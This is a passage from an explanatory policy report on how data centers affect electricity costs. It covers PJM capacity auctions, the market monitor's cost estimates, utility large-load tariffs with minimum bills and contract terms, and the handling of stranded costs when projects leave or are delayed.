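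Regulators have not settled which grid costs data centers must pay. In June 2026, FirstEnergy, which owns utilities in several eastern states, asked FERC to make data centers pay the transmission costs of connecting to the grid, using a method from the gas pipeline industry (Howland, 2026, *FirstEnergy asks FERC to require data centers to pay for transmission interconnection*). FERC then ordered PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 mostly mid-Atlantic and midwestern states, to justify or change its rules for large customers. Ratepayer advocates from five states complained that the order did not address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

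In November, PJM proposed to study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). A joint review should make it easier to see which upgrades a group of projects needs, but it would not by itself determine how to divide the cost of those upgrades.

### Is it discrimination to charge newcomers more?

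Utility law forbids unjust discrimination between customers. Under incremental pricing, a new campus might pay $300 for a kilowatt of capacity that costs a factory across the road $200. Data center developers objected on similar grounds when PJM proposed special terms for large new customers in 2025. Talen Energy, a power plant owner, also called the terms discriminatory.

McHale and Wiseman answer that the law allows customers to be charged different prices when they cause different costs, which is why households and factories pay different rates. They advise states to define large customers by features such as size, timing and flexibility, and to apply the same terms to any industry with a similar effect on the grid. A rule that named only AI companies would be easier to challenge.

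That answer is convincing when a campus is far larger than other customers or needs equipment they don't, but weaker when the only difference is that the campus arrived later. An aluminum smelter and a new campus with the same steady 500 MW demand cost the same to serve from now on. A regulator could reply that the utility planned its existing plants to serve the smelter, which has helped pay for them for decades. But the campus will also be an old customer one day, so an incremental rate needs an end date or some other rule for when the campus's owner starts to pay what everyone else pays.

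The objection can succeed. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory. That plan concerned who loses power in a shortage, so the ruling does not decide whether a state may charge a new campus more. A company that volunteers to pay the incremental cost, as OpenAI could under the Compact, would have little reason to object.

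## Can a data center pay its own bill and still raise other people's?

In regions with a wholesale market, a data center's owner can pay the full incremental cost of serving the site and still make electricity more expensive for everyone else, because all buyers pay the same price, which depends on their total demand. Customers in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest face this risk.

### An example auction

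The effect is clearest in a capacity auction, where the last accepted offer sets the price every plant receives, in dollars per MW-day (one megawatt available for one day).

Suppose a region needs 100,000 MW and the last accepted offer is $100 per MW-day. A developer then adds a 2,000 MW data center campus. The cheaper plants are already taken, so the extra 2,000 MW has to come from old plants whose owners want up to $150 per MW-day to keep them open.

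| | Before the campus | With the campus |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity needed | 100,000 MW | 102,000 MW |
| Price per MW-day | $100 | $150 |
| Other customers pay per year | $3.65 billion | $5.48 billion |
| The campus pays per year | – | $110 million |

The other customers need no more capacity than before, but they pay about $1.8 billion more a year (100,000 MW × $50 × 365 days). The campus pays about $110 million, at the same price as everyone else, and owes nothing further.

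Hardly any of the $1.8 billion pays for serving the campus. The old plants that supply the extra 2,000 MW earn $110 million, which the campus's payment covers. The $1.8 billion goes to the owners of all the other plants, who were willing to supply capacity for $100 or less and now get $150. This transfer from customers to plant owners involves no extra fuel or construction, so even the strict, incremental reading of "full cost" leaves it out.

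A standard economic defense of such transfers is that every buyer in every market has this effect, including a family that moves to the region and buys an air conditioner, and nobody asks the family to compensate its neighbors. A higher price also encourages investors to build. If they can build new plants for $120 per MW-day, they should keep building until the price falls back to about $120, and other customers would end up paying $20 more instead of $50. The defense is good where new supply arrives quickly and cheaply, but elsewhere customers can pay the higher price for years.

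In practice, one campus would rarely move the price this much, but several usually arrive together.

### Prices in PJM

PJM serves about 67 million people in a region that includes Ohio and Virginia. It normally buys capacity three years ahead, but it held its latest auction in July 2026, only about 23 months before the year the auction covered. The prices and total charges below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column gives estimates by the market's independent monitor; the 2025/26 figure is calculated from the monitor's totals.

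| Year starting June 1 | Price per MW-day | Total charges | Part due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | No estimate here |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The price rose more than ninefold in a single auction and has stayed high since. Peter Cavan of Unison Energy, quoted in Utility Dive, expects a 10 MW industrial customer's monthly capacity charge to rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028.

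The price would have risen further without a cap. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to FERC in December 2024 that PJM's maximum price was unjust, and PJM agreed to a temporary cap and floor, which it later extended. In July 2026, the price reached the $325 cap throughout the region. PJM calculated that without the cap, the same offers would have produced a price of about $555 in most of the region and total charges of $29.7 billion.

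For that additional $13.3 billion, PJM would have bought only 77 MW more capacity, because plant owners had already offered almost all their capacity at prices below the cap. On these numbers, the cap was a very good deal for customers. PJM cautions that it does not know what owners would have offered without the cap, and that a cap can discourage investment. Over a longer period, the cap could therefore reduce supply by more than 77 MW.

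Even at the capped price, PJM bought 6,831 MW less capacity than its reliability target, which is meant to limit shortages to about one day in ten years. It expects thinner reserves and more risk, though not necessarily blackouts. New plants and upgrades to old ones added 525 MW in the July auction, while the peak demand forecast had risen by about 1,375 MW, mostly because of large new customers. So far, high prices have not brought the new supply that the economic defense depends on.

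Once the capacity price reaches the cap, another campus can't raise it. OpenAI could then open a 1,000 MW campus in the region and truthfully say that the capacity price had not moved. But the campus would worsen the shortage, so other customers would face a higher risk of outages and might later pay part of the cost of fixing the shortage.

### How much of the increase comes from data centers?

Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets, recalculates each auction without data centers and compares that with the actual result. Its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) attributes $23.1 billion of capacity charges over three auctions to existing and forecast data centers. After the July auction, the firm's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive by email that the total had reached $29.4 billion over four auctions, or 46 percent of all capacity charges.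 He attributed 38 percent of the July charges to data centers.

Much of that money is for data centers that did not exist when PJM held the auctions. In the December 2025 auction, unbuilt data centers accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion, according to Utility Dive. PJM buys capacity for the demand it forecasts, so if a company cancels a data center after the auction, customers still pay the higher price for that year.

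The estimates measure the change in total charges, including what data centers pay for their own capacity, so they exceed the amount that households and other businesses have paid on the data centers' behalf. In the example auction, the same method would attribute $1.93 billion to the campus, including the $110 million that its owner pays. Data centers' own share is larger in PJM, where they make up more of the demand. If they accounted for 10,000 MW in the July auction, they would pay about $1.2 billion of the $6.3 billion.

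The charges also overstate how much customers pay at the auction price. PJM notes that buyers who own power plants or have signed long-term contracts are not exposed to that price for the capacity they already have, so some utilities' customers are better protected than the totals suggest.

Data centers' share of the charges fell from almost two-thirds in the first of the four auctions to 38 percent in the latest, but that doesn't mean their influence is fading. The cap, which began after the first auction, has held down the actual price, and therefore the gap between that price and what it would have been without data centers. Monitoring Analytics says its estimates for 2026/27 and 2027/28 would have been higher without the cap.

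A harder problem is that the method treats data centers as the last customers to arrive. Removing the same amount of air-conditioning demand from the forecast would have lowered the price just as much. The same assumption probably also explains how unbuilt data centers can account for nearly all of the December 2025 figure. Removing them lowers the price so far that also removing the existing ones makes little difference. If the monitor had removed the existing ones first, it would have attributed much more of the cost to them. Singling out data centers is still reasonable because they are the main reason demand is growing, but the calculation doesn't establish that they should pay.

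In recalculating one auction, the monitor also assumes the same supply of power plants. If nobody had expected new data centers, some owners might have closed old plants and others might not have planned new ones, so the price might not have fallen as far as the monitor estimates.

Other analysts mainly blame PJM. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros spent six months reconstructing the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. In *Full of Cold Air* (2026), they estimate that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells access to the reconstruction and other energy data, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

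PJM's figures partly support the argument. In the auction where the price jumped, PJM began using a new method to count how much of each plant's output it can rely on in an emergency. The capacity on offer, as PJM counts it, fell from about 148,900 MW to 135,700 MW, and PJM attributes part of the fall to the new method. PJM also raised its target for reserves from 14.7 percent above peak demand for 2021/22 to 20 percent for 2027/28. Both changes brought the market closer to a shortage before any new campus was connected.

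These explanations are compatible. The price spike may have needed both fast-growing demand and strict supply rules, and removing either one might have prevented much of it. In that case, the $12 billion and the $29.4 billion partly count the same money and should not be added together. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortage to surging data center demand combined with global supply chain problems. The evidence that data centers raised capacity prices by billions of dollars is strong, but the exact amount is much less certain.

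Capacity is also only one part of the wholesale cost of electricity, which rose in PJM from $55.52 per megawatt-hour in 2024 to $82.67 in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics. Capacity accounted for about a third of the increase and energy for most of the rest. More than half of the increase in energy prices came from the cost of fuel and other materials that power plants consume. Growing demand may have contributed to this by making more expensive plants run more often, but a data center does not determine the price of natural gas by itself.

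### Why other studies find lower prices

Most research suggests that growing demand has not raised retail electricity prices and has sometimes lowered them. In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, inflation-adjusted retail prices tended to fall in the US states where electricity demand grew most and rise in states where it shrank. That fits EPRI's finding that data centers modestly lowered average retail rates between 2015 and 2024.

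The comparison between states is weaker evidence of cause and effect than EPRI's study, because demand may have grown fastest where power was already cheap. But the two studies agree, and both are consistent with the PJM estimates.

The most important difference is timing. Both studies end in 2024, before PJM's customers started paying the higher capacity price in June 2025, so their results don't reflect that increase. In the last auction year that the studies even partly cover, capacity cost $28.92 per MW-day, the lowest price since at least 2018/19.

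Those were also years with plenty of spare capacity in PJM. For 2024/25, owners of power plants and customers willing to cut their demand offered about 8,500 MW more than PJM accepted. With that much left over, a new 2,000 MW campus barely raises the price, because the extra capacity costs hardly more than the rest. In July 2026, only about 1,300 MW went unaccepted, so the same campus would have used up all of it. The effect of the same customer can therefore grow from almost nothing to billions of dollars within a few years.

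A data center's effect on other people's bills depends on the region, because many states don't pay for existing power plants through an auction. In Georgia, which doesn't, new plants can raise everyone's rates, but a new data center doesn't increase what an old plant earns. A national average that combines states with and without auctions can hide a large increase in one of the two groups.

Retail prices also include the cost of local wires, meters and offices, which new customers help to pay for. Suppose households pay 7 cents per kilowatt-hour for delivery and 9 cents for power. If a new customer lowers the delivery cost by 0.5 cents and raises the power cost by 0.3 cents, the retail price falls from 16 cents to 15.8, even though the wholesale price has risen. PJM's recent price increases make it harder for savings on delivery to offset the higher cost of power.

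Finally, the average price across all customers can fall even when existing customers pay more. Suppose existing customers use 100 units of electricity at 15 cents each. A data center then adds 10 units at 8 cents each, and the price for existing customers rises to 15.5 cents. The average is now 14.8 cents, so electricity in the state seems to have become cheaper. Researchers can avoid this error by studying household prices separately.

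The retail studies are a reasonable guide to how a data center affects other customers when it joins a grid with spare power plants. The recent auctions are more relevant for a data center joining PJM today, and they suggest a much worse result for other customers.

### What would cancel the price effect?

The most direct solution is for the campus's owner to add new supply by the time the campus opens. In the example auction, 2,000 MW of new capacity offered at a low price would keep the market price at $100. Even at $300 per MW-day, the new plants would cost $219 million a year, less than an eighth of the $1.8 billion in extra charges they would prevent.

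The owner has to add supply that would not otherwise exist. If the owner instead signs a contract with an existing nuclear plant, everybody else loses access to that plant's capacity and the price still rises to $150. The new plant also has to be ready by the time the data center opens. If a campus opened in 2028 and its power plant in 2031, the other customers in the example would pay about $5.5 billion extra in the meantime, even if OpenAI eventually paid for the whole plant.

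The plant's rated output must also exceed the campus's demand, partly because PJM doesn't count all of that output. For its next auction, PJM will credit its standard reference plant with 76 percent of its rated output, according to the *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026). With PJM's reserve requirement included, a campus that draws 2,000 MW at the peak would need about 2,430 MW of such plants.

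PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, has long recommended that new data centers bring their own generation. The American Public Power Association reports that this would limit or remove the effect of uncertain forecasts on other customers, but not the effect of data centers already running. For companies that don't bring new supply, the monitor suggests that PJM cut their power first in a shortage, without paying them for it. PJM would then not need to buy capacity for them. OpenAI's plan to reduce its demand when power is short is similar, but a campus that can cut only a third of its demand still needs capacity for the rest.

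### A separate auction

Monitoring Analytics also proposes a separate auction for data centers. PJM would first run its normal auction without them, so their demand could not raise the price for anyone else. It would then run a second auction in which only new power plants could compete, and each data center would sign a 15-year contract directly with a plant's owner. Local utilities would not be parties to the contracts, so their other customers would not have to pay if a data center or a power company failed.

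Long contracts could also help ease the shortage. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) cites PJM's own conclusion that a price guaranteed for only one year cannot secure enough supply. An investor who has to recover the cost of a plant over decades has good reason to want a longer guarantee.

PJM has worked on a different version, a one-time "backstop" purchase to fill the gap left by its regular auctions. In August, PJM told FERC that the purchase's success depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Maryland's consumer advocate objected that the plan could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). In September, FERC approved only part of the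 plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM delayed the purchase (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

The regular auction still includes data centers. PJM plans to hold the next one on December 9, with a price cap of about $338, and the forecast peak demand is 3.6 percent higher than last time. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM in November to wait. PJM refused, and advocates from five states then asked FERC to postpone the auction and order a separate one for data centers.

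PJM's objections have some merit. Its board chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that delaying the auction so close to its date would disrupt the market and that leaving out data center demand could weaken reliability, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). If PJM stopped buying capacity for data centers but let them connect anyway, every customer would share the shortage. A separate auction therefore works only if data centers without their own supply have to wait to connect or accept being cut off first. In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut off such customers.

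Separate auctions would not remove every price effect either, because data centers would still buy energy in the same hourly market as everyone else. They could raise prices there if the new plants cost more to run than the old ones.

### Paying compensation

The remaining option is to let the price rise and pay other customers back. Anthropic has offered something like this. In the example, full compensation would cost the campus's owner $1.8 billion a year, about 17 times its own capacity bill. A binding promise to compensate would give a company a strong reason to build new supply early, because building would look cheap by comparison.

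Calculating the amount would have all the same problems as the monitor's estimates. Companies that opened campuses in the same year would also need a rule for dividing the total, as they would for a shared line upgrade. Otherwise, each could offer a small payment even though their combined effect on prices was large. If the capacity price is already at its cap, a formula based only on that price could produce a payment of zero for a campus that makes the shortage worse.

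The money would also have to reach people far from the data center. A campus in Ohio can raise the capacity price in New Jersey, where households have no relationship with the campus's utility or host town. A discount for the campus's neighbors would leave out nearly everyone who pays the higher price.

### What OpenAI has promised

In the Compact's energy clause, OpenAI promises to pay for its own electricity and infrastructure, but it does not promise any of these solutions. In the example, it could pay the $110 million and nothing toward the $1.8 billion. If "infrastructure" includes power plants, OpenAI comes closer to promising new supply, but it does not commit to having the plants ready when the campus opens. A local compact could add that commitment, though a document written for one community is an awkward way to protect customers in 13 states. The Compact also leaves out the PJM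 campus that OpenAI will rent in Ohio.

The White House pledge that OpenAI signed in March is more useful here because it explicitly covers new generation. But Bowring told Utility Dive that under PJM's current rules, companies cannot keep their promise to protect consumers from price increases. He thinks only a separate auction would make that possible, and OpenAI can support one but cannot create it.

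## How do electricity tariffs make very large customers pay?

State utility commissions approve the terms on which local utilities serve data centers, though they cannot redesign PJM's auctions. Since 2025, commissions in several states have approved large-load tariffs, which are public schedules of prices and conditions for very large customers. The tariffs apply to any data center above a certain size, including those that OpenAI rents and the Compact does not cover.

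### Why very large customers get their own terms

Ordinary commercial tariffs work because a utility has many customers in different industries. When a factory closes, a warehouse or hospital may be expanding, so the utility can use much of the spare capacity. But a downturn in AI could make many data centers cut back at once.

AEP Ohio, a utility with 1.5 million customers, had this problem early. Data centers in central Ohio drew about 100 MW in 2020 and 600 MW in 2024, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*. By then, more than 50 companies had asked for over 30,000 MW more, which is more than three times AEP Ohio's total peak demand of 9,388 MW in 2023.

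The utility conceded that much of this demand might never appear, but it could not tell which requests were serious. If it built lines for all of them, other customers could be left paying for lines that sat idle. Its engineers warned that connecting new data centers without reinforcing the grid could cause blackouts. In March 2023, it stopped signing new data center contracts in central Ohio.

Two groups then proposed rival solutions (PUCO, 2025). Microsoft, Google, Amazon and a Meta subsidiary backed one, while AEP Ohio, the staff of PUCO (the Ohio commission), the state's consumer advocate and Walmart backed the other, which the commission adopted in July 2025. In its order (copy filed in a Florida rate case by Walmart, 2025), the commission noted that even an industry group had called the difference one of degree. The technology companies had offered to pay for at least 75 to 85 percent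 of the capacity they reserved, depending on the length of the contract. They mainly wanted terms that covered every industry, started at 50 MW instead of 25 MW, and applied only where AEP Ohio could prove a shortage of transmission.

### A separate class

Putting data centers in their own customer class lets a utility set separate prices and conditions for them. It also lets analysts calculate the cost of serving them separately from the cost of serving factories and shopping malls. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) created such a class for Dominion, the state's largest utility, partly to measure more accurately what the company spends on large customers.

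The large-customer class needs a size threshold that companies can't easily avoid. McHale and Wiseman report that a sister company of AEP Ohio in Indiana applies its large-load terms to customers with at least 70 MW at one site or 150 MW across several. AEP Ohio adds up the loads of all the buildings at one location, so four 20 MW data centers count as 80 MW.

A tariff can set separate conditions for data centers without charging them different rates. The Ohio commission emphasized that data centers that forecast their demand accurately should pay the same rates as other large customers. However, data centers under the new tariff cannot join AEP Ohio's programs that base a customer's transmission charge on its demand at one or six system peaks, so they can't lower the charge by using less power only at those times.

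### Paying for equipment up front

A commission can require a new customer to pay for its own substation and line before the utility builds them. If a campus's owner pays $40 million this way, the utility doesn't add that money to its rate base, so other customers don't pay depreciation or a return on it.

This works best for equipment that serves one campus, but commissions don't always require it even then. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, argued that making data centers pay for the transmission lines that directly serve their campuses would have given ratepayers the most immediate relief. Virginia's commission did not address the idea in its 2025 decision.

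### The minimum bill

When the utility pays for the equipment, it relies on the customer's monthly payments to recover the cost. A large customer usually pays an energy charge for the electricity it uses and a demand charge based on its highest power draw that month. The demand charge covers much of the fixed cost of lines and, in some states, power plants.

Suppose a campus contracts for 1,000 MW at a demand charge of $15 per kilowatt a month but uses only 500 MW. It would pay $7.5 million a month for that use, but if the tariff sets an 80 percent minimum, the utility bills it for 800 MW, or $12 million.

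| Highest demand in the month | Bill without a minimum | Bill with an 80% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | $15 million | $15 million |
| 800 MW | $12 million | $12 million |
| 500 MW | $7.5 million | $12 million |
| None | $0 | $12 million |

If the utility's own costs are $15 million a month however much power the campus draws, the half-used campus leaves $7.5 million of that uncovered without the minimum and $3 million with it. The utility may try to recover this shortfall, which is $90 million or $36 million a year, from other customers. A campus that uses at least 800 MW pays the same with or without the minimum.

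Here a tariff can go further than the Compact. OpenAI promised to pay for "the electricity we use," and on the narrowest reading, $7.5 million would be enough. Under the tariff, the utility can collect $12 million however the promise is read.

Before 2025, AEP Ohio's minimum was 65 percent, according to the law firm Vorys. It can now be as high as 85 percent, which would raise the half-used campus's bill from $9.75 million to $12.75 million. Under the formula in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, the minimum rises with the size of the site, from about 60 percent just over 25 MW to 85 percent at about 117 MW.

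AEP Ohio also calculates 85 percent of the customer's highest demand in the previous 11 months, and charges for whichever figure is larger. A minimum based only on past demand would be much weaker. According to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's summary, Kentucky Power proposed a minimum of 90 percent of a customer's highest established demand. Under that minimum alone, a campus that reserved 1,000 MW but never drew more than 200 MW would owe for only 180 MW.

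The minimum payment also depends on which charges the percentage applies to. In Virginia, Dominion's large customers will have to pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for and at least 60 percent of the generation, Cardinal News reports. If the $15 charge consisted of $5 for transmission and distribution and $10 for generation, the minimum for a 1,000 MW campus would be $10.25 million, or 68 percent of the full charge. There is a good argument for a lower percentage on generation, since a utility can sell spare power elsewhere but can't move a line that leads to an empty campus.

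### The years of growth

Most campuses open in stages, so charging for the full 1,000 MW from the first month would bill the owner for capacity it could not yet use. But charging only for actual use would again expose other customers to the cost of unused capacity. AEP Ohio's tariff therefore allows contracted capacity to ramp up over up to four years, with successive yearly minimums of 50, 65, 80 and 90 percent of the final amount.

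The technology companies had proposed 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. With the $15 charge and the 80 percent minimum from the example, the campus would owe at least $6 million a month in its first year under AEP Ohio's schedule and at least $3.6 million under the companies'. Over the four years, the companies' schedule would lower the campus's minimum payments by about $65 million.

### How long the contract lasts

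The minimum bill protects other customers only while the contract runs. AEP Ohio's contract lasts for the ramp plus eight years, up to 12 years in total, although a customer can leave earlier by paying a fee. Dominion's lasts 14 years. In the earlier example of a $1 billion plant depreciated over 30 years, $533 million would still be unpaid after 14 years.

A data center that stays keeps paying like any other customer, but if it leaves and nobody replaces it, other customers may have to pay the remaining costs. For this reason, the environmental group NRDC and two allies recommended contracts of at least 20 years in an August 2026 letter to Georgia's commission. The groups counted at least six large-load tariffs with terms of 15 years or more.

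Opponents of long contracts argue that few companies know how much computing power they will need in one place 20 years from now. Amazon called even AEP Ohio's shorter terms inflexible and too restrictive. But a power plant takes just as long to pay off under a shorter contract, so households bear more of the risk.

### Assigning a power plant to one customer

A commission can also take the new plants out of the shared pool and charge their cost to the customer that needed them. In the first section's example with two new plants, the campus's owner would then pay the full $207 million in the first year instead of $110 million.

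We Energies in Wisconsin proposed something like this in March 2025 for customers of at least 500 MW. This mechanism comes closer to charging the incremental cost than the others described here, but the commission has to make difficult decisions about who receives the money when the plants sell spare power, who pays if construction runs over budget, and what happens to the plants when the contract ends.

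Ohio's commission has done something similar with purchased power, because the state's utilities don't build plants for their customers. AEP Ohio buys electricity at auction for customers who have not chosen another supplier. If a data center on this default rate suddenly increased its demand, everyone else on the rate could pay more.

In August 2026, the commission ordered data centers to give notice before they ramp up, as The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026) reports. AEP Ohio will then buy their power separately and charge them the whole cost. In 2024, the utility had proposed a separate auction for data centers, but it dropped the idea in the settlement. The new order does not keep data centers out of PJM's capacity auction, so their demand can still raise the capacity price that other Ohioans pay.

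### Five tariffs compared

| Utility | Size threshold | Contract length | Minimum demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio | 25 MW | Up to 12 years | Up to 85% of contracted capacity |
| Dominion (Virginia) | 25 MW | 14 years | 85% for wires, 60% for generation |
| Consumers Energy (Michigan) | – | – | 80% of contracted capacity |
| We Energies (Wisconsin) | 500 MW, as proposed | – | 100% of firm demand |
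| Kentucky Power, as proposed | 150 MW | 20 years | 90% of highest established demand |

Dominion's terms take effect on January 1, 2027. Firm demand is the demand a customer has not agreed to cut when power is short.

The minimums for Consumers Energy and We Energies come from NRDC's letter, which does not give their contract lengths. These figures are less certain because the letter's list mixes approved tariffs with proposals. For example, it puts AEP Ohio's minimum at 90 percent, which the company first requested but the commission did not approve.

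A higher minimum percentage does not always mean better protection. A 100 percent minimum that starts at 500 MW would not apply to a 400 MW campus, while AEP Ohio's 85 percent minimum would. Kentucky Power's proposed contract was the longest of those listed, but its minimum depended on how much power the customer had already drawn.

### What happened in Ohio

AEP Ohio's list of data center requests shrank quickly once companies had to commit money. The numbers in New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* come from a letter the utility sent the commission in February 2026.

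| Stage | Data center demand |
|---|---|
| Initial requests | More than 30,000 MW |
| Formal studies requested | 13,023 MW |
| Contracts signed under the new tariff | 5,642 MW |

The utility said the tariff had filtered out "more speculative or uncertain" projects, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). The first drop strongly supports this. More than half of the requested demand disappeared when companies only had to control a site, describe their plans and pay $10,000 to $100,000 for a study, a tiny fee next to the cost of a large data center.

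The second drop is harder to interpret. Companies now had to accept contracts of up to 12 years, minimum bills and, in many cases, collateral. Some of those that withdrew may have had serious plans and taken them to another state. Whether or not a project was serious, its withdrawal costs AEP Ohio's other customers much less before construction than after.

AEP Ohio said it would use the smaller total for transmission planning. In September 2025, its parent company had told PJM to expect 11,100 MW from the Ohio projects under study (AEP, 2025), about twice what companies later signed for.

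The tariff hasn't made all of AEP Ohio's forecasts reliable. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (March 2026) reported that the commission's staff had found the utility's load forecasts significantly overstated, with some data center demand counted more than once. AEP Ohio accepted the corrected numbers. Manufacturers have an interest in the dispute because they help pay for transmission, but double-counted demand is a problem for households too.

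The new terms also don't apply to most of the demand already under contract. AEP Ohio had signed agreements for 12,219 MW before the tariff took effect, more than two-thirds of its current total of 17,861 MW. Those customers keep their old terms unless they expand by more than 25 MW, although the utility's pending rate case could change that.

The tariff also faces a legal challenge. In March 2026, the state's consumer advocate filed a brief with the Ohio Supreme Court defending it, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026).

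### The price can still be too low

A minimum bill protects other customers when a campus uses less than it reserved, but it doesn't correct a price that is too low. If the 1,000 MW campus pays $15 per kilowatt a month but costs $20 to serve, then at full use it pays $15 million a month toward a cost of $20 million, and other customers cover the remaining $60 million a year. At half use, the 80 percent minimum brings in $12 million a month, and the yearly gap grows to $96 million.

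Closing that gap requires changing how costs are allocated, which is a separate and often slower decision. In November 2025, for example, Virginia's commission approved base rates that raise a typical household's bill by about $11 a month in 2026 and a further $2 in 2027. Many residents had complained that Dominion wanted the increase mainly to subsidize data centers. The commission created the new class but asked Dominion to present a plan for dividing generation costs in its 2027 rate case. The advocacy group Clean Virginia criticized the delay in *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025). The current base rates run through the end of 2027, so households may have to wait until 2028 for any change.

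Dominion's spokesman called the decision "a win for Virginia consumers" that would keep data center costs from being passed on to them. That is partly fair, because the commission also declined to include all of Dominion's forecast data center spending in the 2026 and 2027 rates. It counted only projects with signed service agreements or with construction letters signed or pending. But Dominion can recover additional spending later if it proves reasonable, and the minimum bill does not determine how much of that spending households pay.

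The Ohio commission answered the data centers' complaint about discrimination by saying that customers that forecast their demand accurately pay the same rates as everyone else. Here too, those rates may be too low to cover the cost of serving new customers.

### Special contracts

Some utilities serve data centers under special contracts that they negotiate with each customer individually. In *Extracting Profits from the Public*, Martin and Peskoe of the Harvard Electricity Law Initiative argue that these contracts can hide subsidies. A utility has a reason to offer a low price to attract a data center, and it can try to recover any shortfall from its other customers in a later rate case. Because much of the contract is usually confidential, those customers can't check whether the price covers the cost of serving the data center.

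Other customers can cover part of a data center's costs without noticing. If a utility charged a 1,000 MW campus $12 per kilowatt a month for service that cost $15 to provide, the shortfall would be $36 million a year. Spread evenly over 1.5 million customers, that is $2 a month each, which most people could not tell apart from an ordinary rate increase.

Utilities reply that the contracts themselves contain the protection. Southern Company, whose subsidiary Georgia Power uses individual contracts, told investors in 2026 that its minimum bill is "designed to recover all of the costs introduced into the system." That may be true, and a negotiated contract can suit an unusual project better than a standard tariff. But John Wilson, an expert witness for NRDC and its allies, pointed out that outsiders can't test the claim until the utility publishes a cost study for its next rate case, and by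 then the contract is already in force.

Earthjustice therefore asked Pennsylvania's commission not to let large customers use special contracts to opt out of a public tariff. McHale and Wiseman also recommend public tariffs for all large loads. Some utilities already prefer them, and a consumer advocate's witness in Indiana praised AEP Ohio's sister company for choosing a public tariff.

Even where a commission allows special contracts, it could make the main terms public. NRDC's list of these terms includes the contracted megawatts, the length of the contract, the minimum bill and the collateral. Publishing them would reveal little about how a company designs its servers or trains its models. In Ohio, the technology companies' own settlement would have required AEP Ohio to post its standard contract forms on a public website.

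## Who pays if a project is delayed, reduced or canceled?

Even a 20-year contract ends well before a utility has recovered the cost of a new power plant, and the customer can fail before the contract ends. If a customer leaves, uses less power than planned or never arrives, the unpaid cost of whatever the utility built for it becomes a stranded cost that someone else has to cover.

### Thirty-year plants and fifteen-year contracts

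The 1,000 MW campus in the first section needed two new plants at $1 billion each. If its owner leaves when a 15-year contract ends, the utility still has $1 billion to recover. The plants stay in the utility's rate base, and if no new customer replaces the campus, other customers pay about $137 million for them in the following year. Over the remaining 15 years, they pay about $1.56 billion in total, including the utility's 7 percent return. A commission can make shareholders absorb such a cost if it finds that the utility spent the money imprudently, but imprudence is hard to argue when the commission itself approved the plant.

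A delay causes a smaller version of the same problem. If the campus opens a year after the plants are ready, the plants still cost $207 million that year. Other customers are better protected if the contract starts the minimum payments on a fixed date. If the payments start only when the campus first draws power, other customers pay for the plants until then.

### What a departing customer owes

Large-load tariffs handle early departures mainly through an exit fee. The Virginia State Corporation Commission (2025) requires a large Dominion customer that closes or defaults to pay the minimum charges for the rest of its contract. At the $12 million monthly minimum from the previous section, a customer that leaves after year 5 of a 15-year contract owes 120 more payments, or $1.44 billion.

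An exit fee based on the remaining minimum payments shrinks every month and reaches zero when the contract ends, even though half the cost of the plants is still unpaid. According to NRDC, We Energies in Wisconsin proposed instead charging the customer whatever remained unpaid on the facilities dedicated to it. If both plants counted as dedicated, leaving after year 14 would cost the data center's owner $1.07 billion, compared with $144 million under a fee based on the last year of minimum payments.

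Collecting the exit fee doesn't automatically lower anyone's bill, either. Virginia's commission didn't decide how Dominion must treat exit fees in later rates. It only told the company to report them and propose how to treat them.

A customer can also keep its contract but reduce its capacity. In Virginia, it may give up 20 percent of its contracted capacity for free, and a further 30 percent if another customer takes it over, with three years' notice each time. If the 1,000 MW campus gives up 200 MW from the end of year 5, its minimum bill falls to $9.6 million a month, and the utility loses $288 million over the remaining ten years unless it finds another use for the capacity. Michigan's commission allows Consumers Energy's large customers to reduce their capacity once by 10 percent for free, with four years' notice. They normally owe a share of the exit fee for any reduction beyond that.

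The long notice periods give the utility time to find another user for the power plants, though not for lines and substations that serve only the campus.

### Which assurances survive a bankruptcy?

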